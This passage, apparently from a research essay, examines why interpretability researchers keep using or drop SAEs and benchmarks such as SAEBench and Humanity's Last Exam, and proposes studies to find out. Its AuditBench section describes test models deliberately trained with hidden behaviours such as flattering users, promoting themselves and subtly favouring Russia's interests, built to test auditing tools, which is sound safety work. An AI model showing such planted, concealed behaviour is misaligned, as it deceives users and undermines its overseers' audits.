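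In many settings, SAEs for trained and random models got similar scores for reconstruction and automated interpretation, though the gap was wider in small models than in large ones. Heap and colleagues found a difference that these scores did not capture. Features at later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens in trained models, while in random models they mostly still responded to only one or a few.

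Garriga-Alonso thinks this result is mainly evidence that automated interpretation is still poor, and weaker evidence about SAEs themselves. Someone who agrees could reasonably keep using SAEs but ignore one of the most common ways of scoring them.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the SAEs more directly. They trained four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

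These percentages are easier to understand given how unevenly Korznikov and colleagues distributed the features. The commonest were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three per million, with the frequencies spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over 4.3 powers of ten. The commonest 8% of features therefore account for

1 − 10^(−0.08 × 4.3) ≈ 55%

of all feature activity. An SAE can thus miss more than nine tenths of the features and still reconstruct much of the data. This may be good enough for studying common concepts, but it is a serious problem for anyone looking for a behaviour that a model rarely shows.

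Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while holding either the encoder or the decoder at or near random values. These partly random SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretation, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. The other half of each SAE could still learn, however, and every score fell when Chanin used random weights throughout. The scores can therefore be used to tell a trained SAE from a fully random one, but they are much worse for judging whether an SAE has learned the right features.

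### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

The team that built Gemma Scope published evidence against SAEs in March 2025. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. The team trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, including jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

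The researchers expected a classifier that used only a few sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to do better on unfamiliar requests, because it would have less opportunity to learn coincidences. But an ordinary linear probe, which can use the whole activation, was almost perfect even on unfamiliar requests. Classifiers that used several SAE features were also nearly perfect on familiar requests, but did worse on unfamiliar ones.

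The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the researchers had used one to help clean the data. They noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated the two groups very well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed accidental clues of this kind before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned the clues and done worse on new data.

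*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) had also tested SAE classifiers under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels. SAEs sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

Smith and colleagues decided to explore other research areas, at least for the short term. They based this on their own experiment, other teams' disappointing results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, and the shortage of convincing successes. They suspected that the field had invested somewhat too much in SAEs, but they said they weren't committing to giving up on them, and they encouraged others to study why SAEs fail.

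This is how people should behave if their use of a method depends on evidence. The same team did release a larger suite of SAEs nine months later, but its members still thought SAEs were useful for some purposes. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says that SAEs are "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations of what a model is doing, but finds that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

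Gemma Scope 2 also addressed some known problems. Smith and colleagues had found that SAEs detected harmful intent better after extra training on real chat responses, though they still didn't match linear probes. Every base-model SAE in the new suite has a version trained further for the chat model. Google DeepMind also used a form of Matryoshka training to reduce absorption.

### Marks's objection

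Marks, whose earlier work was the basis for both SCR and TPP, disputed what the harmful-intent experiment had shown in an exchange with Nanda. Marks argued that even an SAE that perfectly broke activations down into understandable features might not produce classifiers that worked much better on new data. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. If they do not, a perfect SAE would fail the test too.

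Nanda replied that if the justification for SAEs is practical, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a result slightly worse than the linear probe's, but thought the large gap meant the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. He added that harmful intent might not be a single concept in the model.

Marks is right that the experiment can't show whether the SAE was bad or the reason for expecting SAEs to help was bad. Smith and colleagues partly concede this, saying they became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But Nanda's argument gives someone who needs to detect harmful requests good reason to use the linear probe, whatever the explanation for the SAE's failure.

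Their disagreement also shows why the same evidence can affect users differently. Marks had treated SAEs as a sophisticated way to group activations, so learning that they were incomplete changed little. Marks accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had much more reason to change their minds. It would be sensible for those people to stop using SAEs and for people like Marks to continue.

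### Did research on SAEs decline?

There seems to be no reliable count of SAE papers before and after March 2025. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found 3 publications that used the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. These figures cover a much broader field than SAEs, and the search took place in April 2025, too early to show any effect of the announcement.

Research on SAEs continued. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 138 studies, many of them from 2026. That total doesn't show whether the number of studies rose or fell each year. It also includes work by critics such as Korznikov and colleagues, so some of the continued research tests whether SAEs work. Counting by conference date can also put studies in the wrong year. Heap and colleagues' paper, for example, circulated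 in 2025, but its conference version came out in 2026.

Many of the studies in the review also have different aims. Lamsiyah and colleagues separate whether an SAE recovers the right features from whether people can interpret them, whether the model uses them, and whether they help with a task. Evidence against one of these is not necessarily evidence against the others. For example, in a test of getting a model to answer in a chosen language, a simple direction in the activations scored 84.5 and an SAE-based method scored 42.3. This is a good reason not to use that SAE to control the output language, but a researcher might still use it to look for concepts they hadn't anticipated.

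The continued use of SAEs somewhat supports the convenience explanation. Google DeepMind became less confident in SAEs but released more of them for free, and researchers kept using them. If researchers had simply copied the lab's research priorities, they would have been more likely to stop. Consensus could also explain why some researchers use SAEs to generate hypotheses, because the harmful-intent experiment didn't test that use.

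There is also weak evidence of lab influence. The AxBench paper reported poor results for SAEs in January 2025, and Kantamneni and colleagues published their results in February, both before Google DeepMind's announcement. Garriga-Alonso, who thinks the reaction went too far, says the announcement turned opinion against SAEs. If that is right, it had more effect than the earlier papers. But the announcement also combined several negative results, so the combined evidence, rather than deference to the lab, may have persuaded readers.

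### Humanity's Last Exam after its error review

In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the exam's mentions in 2025 model announcements came after this report. They concluded that criticism seems to have little effect on a benchmark's popularity with developers.

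Less than half of the year remained by the end of July, so mentions evidently became more frequent. However, the exam was new in 2025, and developers might have adopted it faster without the criticism. A better test would compare its adoption with that of a similar new benchmark that received no such review.

The errors may also have mattered less than the 29% suggests. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of the exam, so if the rate applied to all those questions, about 5% of the exam (0.18 × 0.29) would be affected. That would matter a great deal when comparing two models close to the maximum score, but much less for models far below it. FutureHouse's figure doesn't cover errors in other subjects.

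Developers could therefore have accepted the criticism and still found the exam useful for comparing models. They also had a commercial reason to report a score their competitors were reporting. Their behaviour is better evidence that a benchmark can stay in use after criticism than that anyone had judged it valid. It is also only indirect evidence about alignment researchers, who aren't usually trying to sell a model.

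### The seven AuditBench models that passed

Kane and colleagues responded differently to problems with AuditBench. They screened 13 smaller models based on Qwen3-14B and chose seven, instead of drawing on the 56 Llama models behind the standard AuditBench score.

The team decided in advance that each model had to show its trained behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than the original Qwen3-14B, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed. The six that failed included models trained to flatter users, promote themselves and subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests.

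A model can fail this check even if its training worked. If the original model flatters users in 75% of responses and the trained one in 90%, the trained model has learned to flatter more often but still fails, because the difference is only 15 percentage points. Some AuditBench behaviours are also meant to be subtle. The six models that failed were therefore unsuitable for this experiment, but they may still be useful for auditing.

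If a model rarely shows its planted behaviour, even a good auditing tool may miss it and get a low score because of a weakness in the test model. Applying this concern to the standard score would require checking the Llama models too.

Kane and colleagues continued with the seven of 13 models that passed the check. They had set the conditions beforehand, so they couldn't simply keep the models on which their own method worked. Their use of AuditBench therefore depended on the evidence, but a list of its users wouldn't show the effect of the check, because it would include them whether they had kept seven models or all 13.

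### Innocent reasons for continued use

Developers sometimes fix a benchmark without changing its name. After publishing SAEBench, its developers added sae-probes, which tests SAEs on 113 datasets instead of the five in the original sparse probing test. Chanin found sae-probes to be the most reliable metric in the audit. It grew out of the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, so evidence against SAEs helped produce a better way to evaluate them. A researcher who uses SAEBench with sae-probes may have taken the criticism seriously.

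Publication delay is another possible reason. Baack and colleagues note that major AI conferences usually publish papers five or six months after the submission deadline. If a team read Chanin's audit in May 2026 and spent four months on a new project, its conference paper would appear in about February or March 2027. Preprints can appear sooner, but many papers from late 2026 probably reflect choices made before the audit. Delay is a weaker explanation for SAE research in general, since 21 months passed between Google DeepMind's announcement and December 2026.

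Researchers may also keep using a flawed metric because they have nothing better. Someone who wants to compare SAEs for a model other than Gemma 2 2B can't just replace TPP and SCR with RAVEL. They could build a new test, but its results wouldn't be comparable with earlier ones. Using the flawed metric may be the best choice until someone develops an alternative, but reporting its scores without explaining the flaws would be harder to defend.

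In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was shifting from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. The team had found a complete explanation difficult to achieve, but had made progress with methods that translate a model's internal activity into text. This shift may soon provide another test of how researchers respond. If outside researchers also adopt those methods, it will matter whether they first compared them with SAEs or simply followed Anthropic.

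## Which observations would tell the explanations apart?

If researchers use SAEs less after a lab changes its priorities, that alone won't show whether they weighed the evidence or followed the lab. An observation can tell two explanations apart only if it is more likely under one than the other, so it is best to write down what each explanation predicts before looking at the data.

### What each explanation predicts

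| Observation | Consensus | Convenience | Reviewers | Lab influence | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use jumps soon after a lab's free release | No, unless the release brings new evidence | Yes | No, use rises later | Yes | Convenience and lab influence from the other two |
| Researchers rebuild the test for a model that lacks it | Yes | No | Only if reviewers insist | Only if the lab wants it | Mainly consensus from convenience |
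| Researchers use a cheaper test that measures less | No | Yes | No | No, unless the lab does | Convenience from the rest |
| Researchers keep the default settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Authors add the results after review | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Rarely | Reviewers from the rest |
| A lab's mentees use it first | Possibly | Possibly | No clear prediction | Yes | Almost none |
| Teams use it for decisions they never publish | Yes | Yes, if they need some test | No | No | Consensus and convenience from the other two |
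| Use falls when the lab loses interest but gives no new evidence | No | No | No, at least at first | Yes | Lab influence from the rest |

Finding that researchers use a benchmark's default settings would not tell the explanations apart. Researchers who trust a benchmark may also trust its builders' settings, and those short of time won't change them. Researchers worried about reviewers want scores they can compare with those in earlier papers, and those who follow a lab will use whatever settings it recommends.

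Early use by a lab's mentees is almost as uninformative. Mentees have a reason to please their mentors, but they also often know the benchmark best and get help setting it up. Whether the benchmark later spreads to people with no connection to the lab would be more informative.

Two rows together could distinguish consensus from the other explanations, though no single row can. Suppose a team spends a month rebuilding SAEBench's tests for a new model to inform a decision that it never publishes. The work is laborious, no reviewer will see it and no lab will reward it, so the team probably thinks the tests measure something important. Many teams would still have to make the same choice independently to show that the field agrees.

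### Gemma 3 papers before and after December 2025

Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. Its earlier suite covered only Gemma 2, so the release made SAEs much easier to use on Gemma 3. An event study would check whether researchers then used SAEs more on Gemma 3. Since use might have been rising anyway, the study also needs, for comparison, a family of models that got no new suite at that time. Qwen3 would serve until *Qwen-Scope* appeared in May 2026, leaving a window of a little over four months.

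The study should measure the share of interpretability papers on each family that use SAEs. A simple count would also rise if Gemma 3 itself became more popular. The difference-in-differences estimate is

effect = (G_after − G_before) − (Q_after − Q_before)

where G and Q are the shares for Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share rises from 10% to 24% for Gemma 3 and from 8% to 12% for Qwen3. The estimated effect is then 14 − 4, or 10 percentage points. With 200 papers in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 19 points. With only 100 in each, it would include zero.

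*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) used this method to study Meta's release of the language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It compared the weekly GitHub activity of about 6,400 people who had written code for language-model papers with that of about 4,800 contributors to popular projects outside AI, excluding Meta's staff. The language-model researchers became less active in the first week, probably because they were trying out the new model, and then much more active. Estimates of the increase range from 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period.

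Habibi is cautious about calling this an effect of LLaMA. The researchers' activity was already rising moderately before LLaMA's release, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks afterward. When Habibi used only data from before GPT-4, the increase was smaller but still significant. Habibi also had no direct data on who used LLaMA. A study of Gemma Scope 2 could get better data on use, because code that loads SAEs through SAELens has to name the suite. The study would also need the date each paper first became public and the models each paper covered.

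The main threat to this comparison is an event that affects only one model family. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, inside the window. If SAE researchers switched to it from Qwen3, Qwen3's share would fall and the effect of Gemma Scope 2 would look larger than it was. Counting Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 together would reduce this problem.

The announcement date is also an imprecise cutoff. The technical paper credits Callum McDougall with leading early access, so some people had the SAEs before December, and many projects that began afterwards will have taken longer than four months. Qwen-Scope allows a second test. If free suites increase use, Qwen's share should start to catch up after May 2026.

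A clear jump would fit both convenience and lab influence. However, Google DeepMind had already said it was giving less priority to basic SAE research, so it made the method easier to use without strongly endorsing it. If convenience drives adoption, the increase should be largest among studies that need SAEs at many layers, which take a lot of compute to train. A wish to follow the lab should affect projects about equally, however much compute they need.

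### What authors add after review

If reviewers are responsible for much of SAEBench's use, authors should often add its scores between submission and the final version, mainly when a reviewer has asked for them. Suppose 60 SAE papers lack the scores at submission. Reviewers ask for them on 15 papers, and authors add them to nine of those (60%). Authors also add them to five of the other 45 (11%). The 11% is a rough guide to how often authors who were asked would have added the scores anyway.

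The study needs the first draft and the revised version of each paper, along with its reviews. Lu (2026) warns in *From peer review nuances to best practices* that later revisions may have overwritten the first drafts at ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several language-processing conferences, keeps both versions. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) dealt with a similar problem at ICLR 2022 by downloading the review pages before and after authors replied. Someone could save the drafts from a future conference in the same way.

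Other projects have already developed methods for analysing such data. *ARIES* (2023) links reviewers' comments to the edits that authors made in response. One of its methods uses a language model to assess whether an author probably wrote a new paragraph to address a particular comment. *CASIMIR* (2024) compares successive versions of papers from OpenReview, the site that hosts ICLR's reviews, and sorts 5.2 million edits by purpose. About 42% changed a paper's content, and the rest changed language, grammar or formatting.

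The parts of a paper that contain benchmark results change a lot between versions. In data from EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference, Lu measured the difference on a scale where 0 means identical text. The median was 0.31 for methods and results, compared with 0.13 for sections such as the introduction and conclusion.

Reviewers don't make requests at random, which is the main threat to this comparison. They are more likely to ask for SAEBench when it is relevant to the paper, and authors are also more likely to add it unprompted in those cases. Comparing 60% with 11% would then overstate the reviewers' effect. Matching papers that make similar claims would reduce this bias, but the study would still miss authors who expected a request and included the scores from the start.

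Authors have a strong incentive to comply with reviewers' requests. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), ICLR accepted about 56–58% of papers whose scores rose after the authors replied, but only 8–12% of those whose scores stayed the same. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), which analysed reviews from 2024 and 2025, lists evidence-backed clarifications among the biggest contributors to a successful reply.

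*AI for Auto-Research* also describes an audit of ICLR 2025, which found that authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper while replying to reviewers and failed to keep about a quarter of them in the final version. Missing experiments were among the most common failures. Broken promises to run a benchmark would be useful evidence about why authors use it. An author who promises SAEBench scores but leaves them out after acceptance may have run out of time, but may also have cared more about satisfying the reviewer than about the benchmark.

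### Choosing when every option costs the same

A survey could ask researchers who have published SAE papers which evaluation they used in their latest project, and which they would have used if every option, including a test of their own design, had already been installed and took an hour to run. Further questions would keep these conditions and remove other motives one at a time. For example, respondents could assume that no reviewer would see the result, that the same organisation had built every option, or that earlier papers had reported scores on all of them.

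Suppose 100 respondents had used SAEBench and 45 say they would have chosen something else if it had been equally convenient. If they are right, those 45 chose SAEBench because it was more convenient. Some of the other 55 may have chosen it to compare their scores with earlier ones, not because they think it is the best measure. The question about earlier papers would help to identify them.

The main problem with the survey is that its answers may be wrong. People are often poor at predicting their own choices, and saying they picked the most valid test sounds better than saying they used the one already installed. The survey's organisers could check by giving a random half of the respondents a working copy of the test they said they preferred. If those respondents used it no more often in their next papers than the other half did, either the effort of setting up the test had not been the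 obstacle or the stated preference was weak.

The data would come from people who have written SAE papers, a small group whose most enthusiastic members might be the most likely to reply. CaML's polls instead asked people about their beliefs, and what someone believes about benchmarks in general is a poor predictor of which one they would choose.

### Equally free benchmarks from labs and outsiders

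To test for lab influence, someone could compare pairs of benchmarks, one from a frontier lab and one from outsiders, that take the same money and effort to use. Two free benchmarks can still differ in effort. In Chu and colleagues' data, benchmarks whose code ran without changes had significantly more citations than those with no accessible code, but benchmarks whose code needed fixing did not. The pairs should therefore match on setup time as well as purpose, release date and the models they cover.

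The study would count the later papers that use each benchmark and whose authors have no ties to its builders. Suppose the lab's benchmark had more of these papers in 21 of 30 pairs. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The study would need data on the authors' employers, mentors and funders, as well as testers to time how long each benchmark takes to set up. Alignment research probably doesn't have 30 good pairs.

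One possible pair shows how hard it is to match them. A month after Qwen-Scope appeared, He and colleagues described a separate set of free SAEs for Qwen3. Their SAEs are for the chat models, whereas Qwen-Scope's Qwen3 SAEs are for the base models. He and colleagues also used public training data and covered three locations in each layer instead of one. A researcher studying chat models might choose the second set regardless of their opinion of Alibaba, while someone studying Qwen3.5 would need Qwen-Scope.

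The main threat is therefore that the matching may miss ways in which a lab's benchmark is better or suits more projects. Chu and colleagues found no detectable difference between benchmarks with and without industry involvement, but their finding has the same limitation because they didn't match the benchmarks on cost or quality.

An experiment could avoid this by describing the same benchmark to every participant and changing only the name of its builder. Lu ran a similar test in which language models, acting as reviewers, scored the same papers with and without the authors' names and affiliations. Three of the four models gave slightly higher scores without this information, although earlier studies had reported a bias towards prestigious authors. Human researchers may react differently to a lab's name, but the same method would work with them.

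### The predictions applied to SAE evaluation

The table below applies the eight predictions to SAEBench and the other ways of evaluating SAEs. "Observed" means the evidence fits the explanation's prediction, "ambiguous" means the evidence is indirect or fits only under some interpretations, and "unknown" means there seem to be no suitable data.

| Observation | Consensus | Convenience | Reviewers | Lab influence |
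|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump after a free release | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rebuilding the test | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cheaper substitute | Ambiguous | Observed | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Default settings | Observed | Observed | Observed | Observed |
| Results added after review | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Early use by mentees | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Unknown | Ambiguous |
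| Private decisions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lab's change of mind | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |

Only five of the 32 cells are observed, and four of them are in the row that separates nothing.

**Jump after a free release.** Papers using Gemma Scope 2, including *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, had appeared by May 2026. Without a comparison model family, they don't show that the release increased the use of SAEs. They are also evidence about SAEs rather than SAEBench.

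Several teams have trained their own SAEs for models that had no free suite. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology questions, used the first Gemma Scope for its main results on Gemma 2, but trained its own SAE for Gemma 4 because Google had not released any. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) also trained SAEs on Gemma 4, using the model's activations for 50,000 images.

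These teams evidently wanted SAEs enough to build them, but small ones can take very little computing power to train. *BioRefusalAudit* trained one of its additional Gemma 2 SAEs on a laptop graphics chip with 4 GB of memory. More importantly, the teams rebuilt SAEs and not SAEBench's tests for them, so their work gives little evidence of whether they value SAEBench.

Chanin called SAEBench the de facto standard in May 2026, but in November Delisle and Tan wrote that researchers primarily evaluate SAEs in two simpler ways. One is variance explained, or how much of the variation in the activations an SAE reconstructs. The other is how much removing a feature damages the language model. Chanin may have had in mind papers that propose new SAE designs, while Delisle and Tan were describing SAE research more broadly.

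The simpler measures can be badly misleading. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction, and the SAEs failed to explain 33% of the remaining variance. Researchers still use such measures even though SAEBench is free, as we would expect if convenience drove adoption. This evidence isn't decisive, because the measures are older than SAEBench and some researchers may consider them good enough.

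Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemma Scope 2 is also ambiguous. The technical paper reports sparsity, reconstruction accuracy and automated interpretation, but no SAEBench scores. Three of its six authors (McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda) had co-written SAEBench. They may have wanted to save effort or doubted that the full set of scores was worth reporting. Either way, they passed up a chance to promote the benchmark, which counts slightly against lab influence.

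The repeated use of layer 12 suggests that researchers rely on default settings. Gemma Scope 2 allows a finer test because its sample code uses different settings from the ones its instructions recommend. The code on Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page loads an SAE with about 16,000 features, of which 10 to 20 are active at a time. The text below it generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features, with 30 to 60 active. A paper's settings could therefore show whether its authors copied the code or followed the advice.

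Two papers show how easily this test could go wrong. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* used the recommended sparsity with three different widths, so its author did not just copy the code. Karne used 16,000 features with 10 to 20 active, as in the code. But Karne studied every layer and could not have followed the advice, because Google DeepMind released the medium sparsity at only four layers of each model. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B* page also starts with a 16,000-feature SAE, which may be another reason researchers choose that width.

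**Early use by mentees.** SAEBench's builders had close ties to frontier labs. Its 15 authors include three from Google DeepMind and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, and two others, Eoin Farrell and Yeu-Tong Lau, had already written a paper with Conmy in 2024. But finding out who used the benchmark first would require sorting the early papers that used it by their authors' mentors and employers.

Comparing submitted and final papers could show which results were added after review and so fill in the row on reviewers. Private use is harder to study because a team that chooses an SAE for internal work has little reason to publish how it chose. Confidential interviews might be the only way to find out.

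Google DeepMind published disappointing results when it reduced its SAE research, so any later fall in the use of SAEs could have been a response to the results or to the lab's decision. Some researchers continued to work on SAEs, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* appeared in October 2026. But without a reliable count of papers, nobody can tell whether use fell.

### Causes that act at different stages

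More than one explanation can be true, because one cause can start a benchmark's use and another can sustain it. Google DeepMind's release of Gemma Scope gave researchers SAEs that few could have afforded to train. Free weights, SAELens and course materials then helped the suite spread to people with no connection to the company. Once enough papers had reported results on Gemma 2 2B, reviewers had a reason to ask for the same comparison. The first two steps have good evidence behind them, but the third is still a guess.

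BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, may have spread in a similar way. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that 65 papers at NeurIPS 2021, about 3% of the total, studied BERT or ran experiments on it. It argues that releasing a model can draw research towards particular topics, because the available tools influence what researchers choose to study. By 2021, however, an author could have picked BERT because the code was familiar or earlier papers had used it, without thinking about Google.

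How important each cause seems therefore depends on when the groups are surveyed. Suppose five groups with ties to a lab adopt its benchmark in the first year, 25 more adopt it in the second because it is free, and another 30 in the third because reviewers expect it. In a survey at the end of the third year, half of the 60 groups would cite reviewers and only one in twelve would cite the lab, even though the benchmark would not exist without the lab.

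The four studies would also cover different stages of adoption. An event study is best at detecting what starts or spreads the use of a benchmark, while a comparison of submitted and final papers shows what reviewers do once the benchmark is familiar. These two studies could therefore give different answers and both be right.

Removing the original cause of adoption may also have little effect later. If a lab withdrew its benchmark files in the first year, most groups would have to stop using them. By the third year, many would have their own copies, and reviewers might still ask for the scores.

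Consensus may also form after a benchmark is adopted. A group might start using SAEBench because it is free and check only later whether its scores make sense. The group may then keep using it because of a judgement that played no part in the original choice. A single survey would probably miss this change, so researchers would need to question the same groups when they adopt a benchmark and again a year or two later.
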